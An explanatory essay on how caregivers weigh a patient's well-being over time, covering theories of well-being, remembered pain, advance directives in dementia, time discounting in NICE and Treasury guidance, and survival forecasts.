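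On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. The man wants to rest this morning and also wants to walk at his daughter's wedding. If his actual desires count, his score depends on how strongly he wants each. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, explains that most philosophers no longer accept this version because people can want something out of ignorance or in a passing mood, get it, and find no value in it. John McEnroe, one of her examples, described feeling empty after reaching the top of professional tennis. Most desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if he were well informed and rational. If the man really knew what his tenth week would be like, he might want to exercise, even if he tells the nurse today that he wants to rest.

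Desire theories also make it hard to say when a benefit occurs. Suppose that in March the man wants to walk at a wedding in September, and he does walk there. The caregiver could credit the benefit to March, when he had the desire, or to September, when he got what he wanted. Velleman rejects the March answer because he thinks later events cannot improve how well someone was doing earlier. If the caregiver counts the whole year equally, the total is the same either way. But if her horizon is only twelve weeks, she will count the benefit only if she credits it to March.

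Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship or achievement, are good for a person regardless of how he feels about them. If achievement is on the list, the painful weeks contain something good, and the nurse might score them at 5 instead of 3. Exercise would then lose only 6 units in the first six weeks and would catch up with rest after nine weeks instead of 15. For the man with cancer and twelve weeks to live, exercise would now total 66 units and rest 60, so the change of theory would reverse the advice even though his pain and prospects are the same.

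A common objection to such lists is that someone could have everything on them and be miserable. Some philosophers respond by requiring that the person also enjoy or appreciate the good things he has. Hawkins defends a related condition, which she calls *nonalienness*. Something is good in itself for a person at a time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. The response can be a pleasant feeling or a favourable judgement. A child who hates broccoli gets nothing good from eating it at the time, but it contributes to her health, which lets her play soccer and turn cartwheels. Similarly, exercise can be a good choice for a man who finds no value in it yet.

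This also protects against counting one benefit several times. Velleman points out that if a means had value on top of the value of its end, we ought to pursue our ends by the most roundabout route possible. If a designer awards points for stronger muscles, for better walking, and for the visits to friends that walking allows, the system counts one benefit three times and will recommend too much exercise.

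### Pain felt and pain remembered

Even a hedonist caregiver has to decide whether to count the pain a patient feels or the pain he later remembers. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether doctors could improve how patients remembered a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, without reducing the earlier pain. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a normal procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so it could not influence what they did earlier. Patients did not know which version they had. Every minute, a computer prompted them to rate their pain from 0 to 10.

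Peak pain was about the same in both groups, at 8.0 with the longer ending and 8.1 without it, but average pain over the last three minutes was 1.7 with the longer ending and 2.5 without it. Once the sedatives had worn off, patients who had the longer ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 4.9 in the other group. They also ranked the procedure as less unpleasant than the other group did when comparing it with experiences such as a visit to the dentist. The length of the procedure had almost no bearing on how patients remembered it (a correlation of 0.10, against 0.44 for peak pain).

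The researchers hoped that better memories would bring more patients back for another colonoscopy. Over about five years, 53 per cent of patients who had the longer ending returned, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. After adjustment for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher with the longer ending, but the margin of error ran from 2 to 96 per cent. The effect on memory is therefore much better established than the effect on return visits.

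The trial did not show that patients given the longer procedure, who remembered less pain, had suffered more in total. For an individual patient, a mildly uncomfortable extra minute does add to the pain that came before it. But the longer procedures lasted less than a minute more on average, and average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 for the longer version and 99 for the normal one. An earlier experiment is clearer on this point. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute, and on another trial for a minute plus an extra half minute while the water became slightly less cold. Given the choice of which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one.

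If a caregiver wants to minimise pain as the patient feels it, three extra minutes at 1.7 add about 5 to the total on the same scale. She can still accept that extra pain for the sake of what follows. Redelmeier and his co-authors want to improve memories because they influence later decisions and because they can be unpleasant in themselves. Both reasons fit the additive view, since a missed screening can lead to a late diagnosis and a bad memory hurts when the patient recalls it.

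It would be a mistake to make remembered pain the whole objective. A caregiver who minimized only remembered pain would have little reason to keep a procedure short, since patients hardly remember its length, and would be satisfied with a drug that erased the memory but not the pain. But memory still matters, because a patient who remembers Monday's exercise session as awful may refuse Tuesday's. Moving the easiest exercises to the end of the session might improve his memory of it without adding any pain.

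These experiments also give additive theorists a reason to distrust intuitions about Velleman's pair of lives. If people judge a medical procedure largely by its worst moment and its end, they may judge a whole life the same way, which could explain why they prefer the life that improves. But this cannot explain why an election seems a better end to a politician's struggles than a lottery win, because both stories end equally well.

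### Margo

The additive view and a shape-of-life view can have opposite implications for whether someone should go on living. Ronald Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and seems to enjoy every day. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes a description of her as "carefree, always cheerful". While still competent, she signed an advance directive, a document that states what care a person wants if she can no longer decide. In it, she asked that nobody prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

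Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in experiences one enjoys. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual game of golf, which a person can miss without making a mistake about how to live. *Critical interests* come from someone's judgements about what makes a life good, such as a young man's conviction that teaching is a noble profession. Dworkin thinks that critical interests matter more, and that having them fulfilled can be good for a person who never notices it.

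Margo's directive expresses a critical interest in how her life ends, and Dworkin assumes that at her stage of dementia she has only experiential interests left to weigh against it. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the character of the whole play. On his view, her carer should therefore withhold the antibiotics for Margo's own good, although she is happy and her death will bring her no satisfaction.

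Dworkin reaches the same conclusion from Margo's right to run her own life. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that a competent person's decisions bind her carers after she has lost the capacity to change her mind. He admits that this has "austere consequences", since it applies even to a patient who pleads to live. His argument is about who decides, so a carer could accept it and still believe that antibiotics would be better for Margo.

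A carer who adds up pleasant and unpleasant experiences would treat her. If she would live for two more years at 4 units a week, the antibiotics are worth 416 units to her. The old directive would matter only if following or ignoring it changed how someone felt. Velleman compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story, and thinks a person can reasonably accept death with good weeks still to come. But he also gives independent weight to how she fares at each moment, so the carer would still have to weigh how her life goes as a story against the good weeks she would lose.

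Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. In earlier work, she suggested that severe dementia might replace one person with another, so that the directive would belong to somebody else. Dworkin believes that Margo remains the same person, and he concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if she did not. Dresser's case in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) rests instead on the shortcomings of decisions made in advance and on the duty to protect people with disabilities. A healthy woman who signs a directive has never had dementia and may be wrong about what it will be like. On Dresser's view, Margo's carer should look at how Margo is living now and will probably give her the antibiotics.

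Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his claim that patients like Margo no longer have critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that people with dementia can still value things, not just enjoy them, even after they lose their grasp of their life as a whole. For instance, Margo might think it important to be kind to the woman who looks after her. The carer would then have to find out what Margo values as well as what she enjoys. As Hawkins reads her, Jaworska seems to favour a patient's current critical interests over earlier ones, but would turn to the earlier ones once the patient can no longer value anything.

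Hawkins goes further and denies that past wishes ever determine what is good for someone now. She imagines Fariya, who spent years wanting to publish her poems and then became a literary critic. Fariya no longer cares about the poems, and publication would damage her new career. A friend who had them published would harm her, and the friend could see this without weighing her earlier wishes.

Dworkin's defenders can answer that Fariya changed her mind while Margo merely forgot. Hawkins therefore relies on her nonalienness condition. A patient who enjoys her life and is afraid of dying will not respond positively to death, so it cannot be good for her at that time. Dworkin could still say that a fitting end is good for her without being good at any particular time, but Hawkins finds such timeless benefits too strange to accept without a strong reason. This is their underlying disagreement,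 and someone who already believes in shape-of-life value may not find timeless benefits strange. Hawkins also acknowledges that many people with Alzheimer's are frightened or distressed, and even for a contented patient she leaves open whether respect for the directive should outweigh the patient's good.

### What the objective has to specify

Anyone who writes "maximise lifetime well-being" into a care plan or a program has to say what a unit measures and where zero lies. The position of zero made no difference in the hip example because both options lasted equally long, so adding 5 to every week would have left the gap between them unchanged. It matters for Margo because her treatment changes how long she lives. If the scale's zero is in the right place, two more years at 4 a week add 416 units, but if the true zero lies at 5 on that scale, each week counts as −1 and the same two years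 subtract 104.

The specification also needs a rule for combining the weekly scores. A sum and an average rank lives of equal length in the same order, but they can disagree when the lengths differ. Suppose that Margo has lived for sixty years at an average of 6. Two more years at 4 would raise her total but lower her average to about 5.94. A program that maximised the average would let her die, along with anyone else whose remaining years would be good but slightly worse than the earlier ones. If the designer wants the shape of a life to count, he has to say whether it is enough for the scores to rise over time or whether, as Velleman thinks, it matters what led to what, which a program can't learn from a list of weekly scores.

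Velleman even doubts that every patient has a lifetime total. He argues that a cow cannot care about its life over time, so its good moments do not add up to anything. If he is right, a vet could not say that a minute of pain now is better for the cow, on the whole, than a month of pain later. Most people would reject that conclusion, but a designer who accepts Velleman's argument would have to consider whether it extends to people with very advanced dementia.

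Finally, the specification has to state whether and how past wishes count. They might be evidence of what a person would enjoy, part of what is good for her, or a limit on what her carer may do, even for her own good. The specification also has to distinguish a wish she gave up from one she forgot. Dworkin treats as binding only an actual decision that anticipated the patient's situation. If Margo had signed nothing, her carer could use her earlier habits and opinions to work out what was good for her, but could not claim to be following her instructions.

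## Whether later well-being should count for less

A caregiver who knows what to measure must still decide whether a unit of well-being next year counts as much as a unit today. Most people don't treat the two alike in their own lives. Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, suspects that many would choose a pleasant two-day skiing trip this year over a three-day trip in five years, and notes that people put off going to the dentist even when waiting means more pain. Philosophers call this *near bias*, which means caring less about a good or bad experience the further away it is in the future. Near bias that doesn't come from uncertainty is a pure time preference. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference is ever reasonable, and a caregiver also needs to know whether she may have one on someone else's behalf.

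### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

Economists have a reason to discount the future that has nothing to do with impatience. They trace it to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, give the formula that follows from his approach:

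r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which a planner discounts future consumption, meaning goods and money. δ is the pure time preference for well-being (not the discount factor, as it was earlier), g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much well-being from an extra pound. At 2 per cent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound will then do half as much good as it does now, and the planner should discount it by half even if δ is zero.

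This is no reason to discount well-being itself. The planner has already allowed for the later pound producing less well-being, so if she also discounted the well-being for that reason, she would count the same fact twice. Suppose the daughter of the man with the broken hip can pay for ten hours of help at home. In the first few weeks, an hour of help spares him a painful struggle to wash and dress. Next year, when he can walk again, it will spare him very little. She should buy the help now, even if she gives every week of his life equal weight. If he were going to get frailer instead, she should save the hours for later, for the same reason.

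Ramsey wrote that δ should ideally be zero. He called a pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He kept δ in his mathematics partly because people do have such preferences and a theory of saving has to account for them. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that his remark was his settled view. In another piece, he wrote that he pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and that he applied the same perspective to time.

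### The case for temporal neutrality

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of temporal neutrality in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought a person might reasonably care less about a later pleasure because it was less certain, but not merely because it was later. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a rational person cares equally about all parts of his life. According to Sung, most philosophers now regard near bias as irrational.

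Meghan Sullivan argues in *Time Biases* (2018) that a rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, and that distance in time is one such difference. She also points out that someone who keeps choosing smaller goods because they come sooner ends up with a worse future than he could have had.

A man with a near bias might reject both arguments. He can say that distance from the present is not arbitrary, because the present is when he is in pain, and that a smaller total is worse only to someone who already gives all times equal weight. The neutralist has a better reply to the first point than to the second. Every week becomes the present when it arrives, and the man will feel pain and pleasure in his tenth week as vividly as he does in this one. If pain matters because it is present, then the pain of each week will matter when that week comes. But this doesn't prove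 that he must care equally about all his weeks today.

Sidgwick supported neutrality with an analogy between persons and times. Just as a benevolent person does not count a good for less merely because it belongs to someone else, a prudent person does not count a good for less merely because it comes later in his life. Sidgwick saw that the analogy could also be used against prudence. If an egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of others, someone who cares only about the present can ask the egoist why anyone should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. The egoist then has to explain why he favours one person over others but not one time over others.

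### Compensation within one life

David Brink, who defends neutrality in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2011), explains this by compensation. If the man with the broken hip does his exercises, he suffers for six weeks, but he is also the one who later walks well. Nothing would compensate him if the nurse could somehow make him suffer so that the patient in the next bed would walk. Rawls relied on the same difference when he objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person, and so overlook that a gain to one individual does not make up for a loss to another.

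So the egoist's position is less arbitrary than it seemed, and a caregiver can ask more of a patient for the sake of his own later well-being than for anyone else's.

But compensation does not establish that the weights must be equal. A man who counts later well-being at half its value can agree that he will be compensated for his painful weeks, but insist on more than 36 units later for the 18 he loses now. The trade is fair to him because the same person bears the loss and receives the gain, but that doesn't determine how large the gain must be. To show that 19 later units are enough, a neutralist has to go back to the claim that dates are arbitrary.

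### Later regret

People often defend far-sighted choices by saying that the person would otherwise regret it. Rawls made this idea more precise, holding that a rational person plans so that he will never need to blame himself, however things turn out, and will have no complaint at one time about what he did at another. A man who rests in hospital and then limps for thirty years seems to have a complaint about his choice to rest.

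But he could also complain in the third week of his exercises, and a caregiver who listens only to the later complaint assumes that later weeks matter more. She has to compare how much he loses at each time, which again requires the weighted sum.

Later regret is also unreliable because of *future bias*, the tendency to care more about what is still to come than about what is over. Sung illustrates it with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. The nurse tells him that either he has already had a painful four-hour operation or he is about to have a painful one-hour operation. Most people would hope they had already had the four-hour operation, although it would mean more pain over their lives.

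The same bias would distort the judgement of the man who has only twelve weeks to live. At the start of his seventh week, he has six weeks at 6 ahead of him if he exercised, or six weeks at 4 if he rested. The painful weeks are over, so if he is future-biased he will be glad that he exercised, or sorry that he didn't. But over the full twelve weeks, rest gives him 60 units and exercise only 54. A nurse who asked only whether he would thank her later would choose exercise, the worse option, however much it hurt. Preston Greene and Sullivan, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), use a principle about avoiding regret to argue that future bias is irrational. If they are right, a rational patient would count his past pain too, and his regret would be a better guide.

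### Parfit and weakening psychological connections

Parfit bases his own argument for near bias on *psychological connectedness*, the extent to which direct links hold between two stages of a life, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. A man of seventy shares many such links with himself at sixty-nine and few with himself at ten. Parfit thinks that these links are part of what makes it reasonable to care specially about one's own future. Since they nearly always weaken over long periods, he concludes that a person "can rationally care less" about his more distant future. Jeff McMahan similarly claims in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that how much someone should care about a future good depends on the strength of the links between himself now and himself when he will enjoy it.

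Parfit's discount depends on psychological change and only indirectly on time. He points out that it seldom affects the near future, because a person's links to himself tomorrow are not much closer than his links to himself next month. It therefore does not justify putting off the dentist for three weeks. It would not justify resting in the hip example either, since rest is the better choice over a long life only if well-being a year away has about 1 per cent of its present weight, and few people change that much in a year. It could matter for a choice between pleasures at thirty and comforts at eighty.

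A critic can accept Parfit's account of the links and still reject the discount. Even when few direct links remain between a man at thirty and the same man at eighty, each year of his life overlaps heavily with the next. Parfit calls this overlapping chain *psychological continuity*, and it lasts throughout an ordinary life. If continuity justifies concern for one's own future, the distant future can deserve as much concern as the near future. Parfit's argument works only if the direct links, which he calls *connectedness*, also matter, and people who feel as attached to their old age as to next year will see little reason to accept that.

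Dale Dorsey also defends a bias towards the near term, in *A Near-Term Bias Reconsidered* (2019). One can defend such a bias without relying on Parfit's view of persons by comparing it with partiality. As Beard and Kaczmarek point out, a parent can care most about her own child without believing that his well-being is worth more than a stranger's. Her relationship to him gives her reasons that other people don't have. They suggest that a person may likewise have stronger obligations to his present interests than to his future ones. Most of their paper, however, concerns discounting between generations, where the people who gain are not the people who lose.

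The comparison removes one objection to near bias, since the biased man no longer has to claim that pain next year is less bad than pain today. It also makes the bias personal to him, because his reasons depend on his present position in his own life. His nurse doesn't share that position, so she would need a reason of her own to favour his present self over his future self.

### A young child and the later adult

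Small children are less connected to their later lives than almost anyone else. A boy of four will remember very little of this year when he is forty, and he will have given up nearly all his present aims. If a parent weighted each year of his life by how connected he is to it now, his adult years would hardly count. She would have little reason to make him brush his teeth or accept an injection, except for the benefits he would get as a child.

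Hardly anyone would accept that advice, and Parfit's view does not require it. His argument concerns how much a person may care about his own future because it is his. The parent's concern for the adult doesn't have to depend on how strongly the boy is connected to him. The adult will exist and his toothache will hurt, and she can do something about it now. McMahan recognises a similar point about injuries before birth. A fetus may have only a weak interest in its distant future, but the person who later lives with the injury has strong interests of his own.

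Parfit's view does affect the parent's claim that the boy will be compensated. Parfit compares a caregiver imposing a hardship on a child for the child's own greater benefit as an adult with imposing it for a similar benefit to someone else, such as the child's younger brother. Most people think the two cases differ morally, because the burden isn't unfair if the child himself gains. Parfit suggests that when the links between the child and the adult he becomes are weak, the first case becomes more like the second.

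Suppose that years of daily violin practice would lower the boy's well-being by 100 units in childhood and raise it by 120 in adulthood. A parent who adds up the well-being in his whole life will make him practise. A parent who accepts Parfit's suggestion also gives the 120 units full weight, but she may still refuse to make him, as she would probably refuse to take 100 units from one child to give 120 to another. An injection causes the boy a minute of pain and may save the adult from serious illness, so she can easily justify it even if she thinks of them as two people. On this reading, weak connections between the child and the later adult are a reason not to impose heavy sacrifices on children for modest later gains, but they don't excuse neglecting the future.

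The same reasoning led Parfit to suggest that we should criticise great imprudence as immoral. He describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer terribly in fifty years. If the boy may rationally care less about a future self with whom he has so little connection, it is harder to call him irrational. But his attitude to the older man then resembles an attitude to another person, and it is wrong to inflict a terrible illness on another person for the sake of small pleasures. Parfit's theory therefore doesn't excuse someone who neglects his old age, since it treats that neglect as immoral, which is a more serious charge than foolishness.

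### Discounting on someone else's behalf

But suppose a person may discount his own later well-being. Sung argues that other people should then discount it too when they act for his sake. She begins with the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle about future bias. A hospital has mixed up its charts, and your daughter either has just had a painful four-hour operation or is about to have a painful one-hour one. Hare thinks that if the daughter is on the other side of the world, most parents will hope that the shorter operation is still to come, since her life will then contain less pain. If she is lying in front of them, they will hope that the longer one is over. He argues that distance should make no difference, and that in both cases parents should want the ordeal to be over, as the daughter almost certainly does.

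Sung extends this to near bias. She thinks it would be strange if proper concern for people led us to have preferences for them that contradict their own. People care more about their near future than their distant future, so on her view we should too when we care about them. She suggests that someone who is indifferent between another person suffering now and suffering many years from now has failed to imagine what that person is going through.

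The experiments Sung cites tested attitudes to the past and the future, so they bear on her claim only indirectly. In a study by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, most participants gave equal consideration to all parts of another person's life. In a later study by Greene and colleagues, most participants wanted the other person's good experiences to be in the future and the bad ones in the past. Greene and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier participants judged an unidentified person, while their own participants had rich biographical information and came to identify with the person described. That explanation fits Hare's puzzle, but comparing two separate studies is a weak way to test it.

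In *What is for me is not for you* (2011), Konstanze Albrecht and colleagues studied choices between sooner and later rewards more directly. They found that people chose more patiently for someone else than for themselves. Brain scans also suggested that an immediate reward engaged people's emotions less when it was for another person. This is consistent with Sung's idea that detachment produces patience. But the patient choice could also be the better one, because the person making it isn't tempted by the immediate reward, and experiments of this kind can't show which attitude is right.

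Sung considers the objection that a parent should not take on a child's irrational preferences when they would make the child's life worse. She replies that this may reflect something special about parents and children. A doctor who thinks a patient's choice is irrational will still go along with it, out of respect for the patient's control over his own body.

The example of the doctor does not fully support Sung's argument. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal while still believing that treatment would be better for him, and she may try to persuade him for that reason. She lets his preference decide what happens without adopting it as her own view of what is good for him. In terms of the weighted sum, she does not change the weights but accepts that she may not act on the total.

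If near bias is merely permissible, a caregiver also has no obvious duty to copy it. A man may be free to spend his savings this year and be poor in old age, but it doesn't follow that the person who manages his money may spend them for him. The case for copying the bias is stronger if the person being cared for has thought about the future and endorses the bias, and weaker if that person is a small child who has no view about being forty.

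It is also unclear which of the man's preferences the caregiver should adopt, because they will change. Suppose he lives for two weeks, and in each week he gives full weight to that week and half weight to the other. If the caregiver adopts only his present preferences, she gives the second week half the weight of the first. If she adds together the preferences he has in both weeks, each week gets a weight of 1.5, so she is temporally neutral again. If he is also future-biased, and in the second week cares nothing about the first, the totals are 1 for the first week and 1.5 for the second, so she should favour the second. Sung could reply that the man now has only his present preferences. But counting only those already favours the present man over the later one, which is the point in dispute.

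Sung's remarks about parents raise a similar difficulty. She admires parents who sacrifice their own present well-being for a child's near future, but thinks it excessive to do so for the child's pension, which she calls overparenting. Her view is explained more simply by a grown child's ability to save for himself than by the idea that his old age should count for less. This also explains why she makes an exception for a child whose disability will prevent him from ever becoming independent. His old age is no nearer than anyone else's, but he cannot save for it himself.

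Her main conclusion is that people who discount their own distant future should be more willing to give up some of it to relieve strangers who are suffering now, for example by saving less for a comfortable retirement and donating the difference. This doesn't depend on copying other people's near bias. She argues that even if people should give strangers' well-being equal weight whenever it occurs, they would be putting themselves too far ahead if they refused to give up something they value so little.

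### How NICE discounts health

NICE explicitly discounts other people's later health. Its committees compare a treatment's costs with its health benefits, and under the March 2026 version of its manual, analysts should discount both at 3.5 per cent a year. A committee may also consider a rate of 1.5 per cent if the treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and will probably keep them well for a very long time.

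| Rate per year | Who uses it | Weight of a healthy year 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | NICE, as its standard rate | 36% |
| 1.5% | NICE, in exceptional cases | 64% |
| 0.5% | The Treasury, as the part for pure time preference | 86% |
| 0% | Someone who is temporally neutral | 100% |

The choice between NICE's two discount rates makes a large difference for young patients. If a treatment gives a child sixty more years in full health, those years count as about 25 at 3.5 per cent and about 39 at 1.5 per cent.

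Committees rarely accept the lower rate. Maloney and Afentou, in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, found 14 appraisals since 2007 whose final guidance referred to it. Only four met the criteria, mostly for very rare diseases or for children. Committees rejected the lower rate in the others for reasons such as thin evidence of long-term benefit, or damage that the treatment could not reverse. NICE still recommended the treatment in 93 per cent of the 14 appraisals, including most of those in which the committee rejected the lower rate.

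Pure time preference cannot explain these rules, because they can give different weights to equally distant years. A healthy year three decades away may keep 64 per cent of its weight if it follows a cure for a fatal childhood disease, but 36 per cent if it follows treatment for a milder illness. The criteria look more like a way of giving priority to severely ill patients, combined with a demand for good evidence that the benefit will last. A caregiver who cared about severity and evidence could account for them separately, without changing the weight of later years.

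The Treasury's method separates the reasons more clearly. In HM Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects, *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the 3.5 per cent discount rate in force early in 2026 consisted of 2 percentage points for expected growth in consumption, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and 0.5 for pure time preference. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that the Treasury set the rate for health at 1.5 per cent because the argument from growing wealth did not apply to it. Although an extra pound matters less to people who are richer, an extra year without pain may matter to them just as much.

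The evidence for even the remaining half a point is limited. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate, report that some views of welfare imply a pure time preference of zero and that there are few good estimates of what the public prefers. They kept 0.5 per cent based on the best available evidence and expert opinion. They also recommended a single rate of 3 per cent for all projects, including health, but would let the monetary value of health rise over time. If that value rises by 2 per cent a year, a healthy year 30 years from now counts for about 75 per cent as much as one today.

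The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026). Several years earlier, NICE had reviewed whether to lower its standard rate and end the favourable rates for special cases, as *NICE's Discounting Review* (O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe, 2021) discusses. NICE concluded that there was "an evidence-based case" for 1.5 per cent but kept 3.5 per cent because of the wider effects on policy and the health system. The ABPI (2022), the trade body for British drug companies, quoted that decision and objected to it. Its members had an interest in the outcome, since a lower rate makes medicines with distant benefits look like better value.

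In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among consultants, Matthew Taylor explains discounting by saying that people generally prefer good experiences sooner and put off unpleasant ones. He gives the example of delaying a visit to the dentist even though waiting might make things worse. This describes near bias accurately, but most people would want a caregiver to resist that bias in the dentist example.

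His colleague Hayden Holmes doubts that people treat health like money, which they can save or trade. He thinks many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later, and imagines offering them a choice between ten years at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full health, and five years at 1 followed by five at 0.3. But the steady option has the higher total, 8 against 6.5, and even someone who discounted the future at 15 per cent a year would choose it. To find out whether people discount their own health, a researcher would have to make the totals equal, for example by raising the last five years of the second option to 0.6. People who still chose the steady option might do so partly because they dislike decline, which is a preference about the shape of a life.

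Holmes adds that the basis for NICE's rate is unclear. A health service with a limited budget may have reasons to discount that a bedside nurse doesn't, since money it doesn't spend this year can pay for other patients' care later. If she used the Treasury's old 3.5 per cent rate for her own objective, more than half of her discount on the man's walking would reflect a forecast that the country will be richer by then.

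## How far ahead to plan when forecasts are poor

A nurse who rejects pure time preference gives every week of the man's life equal weight, but she may still have reason to use a shorter horizon. He may die before the improvement in his walking makes up for the painful weeks, and she may be wrong about how much it will improve. These two possibilities call for different corrections, though people often combine them in a single discount rate.

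### The risk of death as a discount factor

Suppose the man has the same chance, h, of dying each week, whatever he does. He is alive now, so he will be alive next week with probability 1 − h, the week after with probability (1 − h)², and k weeks from now with probability (1 − h)ᵏ. The weeks after his death add nothing. His expected well-being is therefore

u(0) + (1 − h)·u(1) + (1 − h)²·u(2) + …

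This is the discounted sum again, with a discount factor of 1 − h that reflects only his chance of survival. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same equivalence in reinforcement learning, where a program with a discount factor of 0.9 plans as if everything had a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

In the hip example, exercise is better over a long life only if the weekly factor exceeds 0.918, so rest is better when the weekly risk of death is above about 8.2 per cent. At that risk the man has about 12 weeks left on average, whereas he needed more than 15 weeks for exercise to be better when the date of his death was certain. If a constant risk gives him 13 weeks on average, he should exercise, although he should rest if he were certain to die in 13 weeks, since rest would then give him 64 units and exercise 60. About two-thirds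 of men at that constant risk die before exercise has done them more good than rest would have, but the few who live for many months gain enough to outweigh this. A nurse who plans for the average lifespan and ignores the spread around it can therefore choose wrongly.

She can make a similar mistake by averaging the risk itself. Suppose tests leave it equally likely that his weekly risk is 1 per cent or 17 per cent. He should exercise, because exercise gains him about 171 units if his risk is low and loses him only about 8 if it is high. But the average risk, 9 per cent, seems to favour rest. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that uncertainty about a constant risk also amounts to a discount function, but not an exponential one. The weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because a man who has survived for months probably has the low risk.

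Weights of that shape made caregivers procrastinate in the earlier example, but the nurse won't procrastinate if she learns from her patient's survival. Each week that he lives, she divides the original weights by the chance that he would live this long. This changes all the remaining weights by the same factor, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for keeping to a plan.

All of this assumes that both choices carry the same risk of death. If lying in bed makes him more likely to die, each option needs its own survival probabilities.

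### Doubt about whether the treatment works

Now suppose he will certainly live, but exercise may not help him. With probability p it brings him 6 units a week after the sixth week, and otherwise he gets 4, as he would with rest. Over N weeks, the expected advantage of exercise is

2p(N − 6) − 18

so exercise pays when p exceeds 9/(N − 6). Over 52 weeks, p must exceed about 0.20, and over 26 weeks it must exceed 0.45. Over thirty years even a 1 per cent chance would be enough, though only if failed exercise does no lasting harm, and few people can tell a 1 per cent chance from none.

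A discount rate is a poor way to express this doubt, because it shrinks distant weeks most, while the doubt shrinks the expected gain in every later week by the same proportion. Discounting would remove much of the value of a vaccine whose sixty years of protection are well established, but none of the value of an unproven painkiller taken tonight.

The nurse may also count her doubt twice, for example if she thinks exercise has a 0.3 chance of working and then applies a weekly discount factor of 0.98 because the future is uncertain.

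| What she allows for | Advantage of exercise over 52 weeks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 74 |
| The discount factor of 0.98 | 36.5 |
| The 0.3 chance of success | 9.6 |
| Both | −1.0 |

Exercise still comes out ahead with either adjustment alone, but the two together favour rest. If the man really has a 2 per cent chance of dying each week, both adjustments belong in the calculation and he should rest. If the discount only reflects her doubt about exercise, she has counted that doubt twice and rejected a treatment worth trying.

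### How well clinicians forecast survival

These calculations need an estimate of how long the man will live, and doctors' estimates are often very inaccurate. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked doctors who had referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago how long each patient had left. They compared the answers with the dates of death for 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. 20 per cent of the predictions came within a third of the actual figure, 63 per cent were too optimistic and 17 per cent were too pessimistic.

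On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died within days of a hopeful forecast inflate that average. The median prediction, which *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives as 77 days, was a little over three times the median survival. The doctors gave these estimates to researchers, not to patients, so a wish to spare patients' feelings is not an obvious explanation. Doctors who had known a patient longer were more likely to be wrong, and the most experienced quarter of doctors were the most accurate. Christakis and Lamont suggest getting a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less involved.

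An error of that size would reverse the advice in the hip example. Exercise leaves the man 10 units better off if he lives the 20 weeks his doctor expects, but 16 units worse off if he lives only a third as long, because he then spends most of his remaining life in pain. In a commentary printed with the study, the doctor Julia Smith describes a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith was hopeful and didn't want to scare her, so she did not discuss resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a breathing tube in intensive care. Her husband was devastated, and Smith believed that her own optimism had prolonged the woman's dying.

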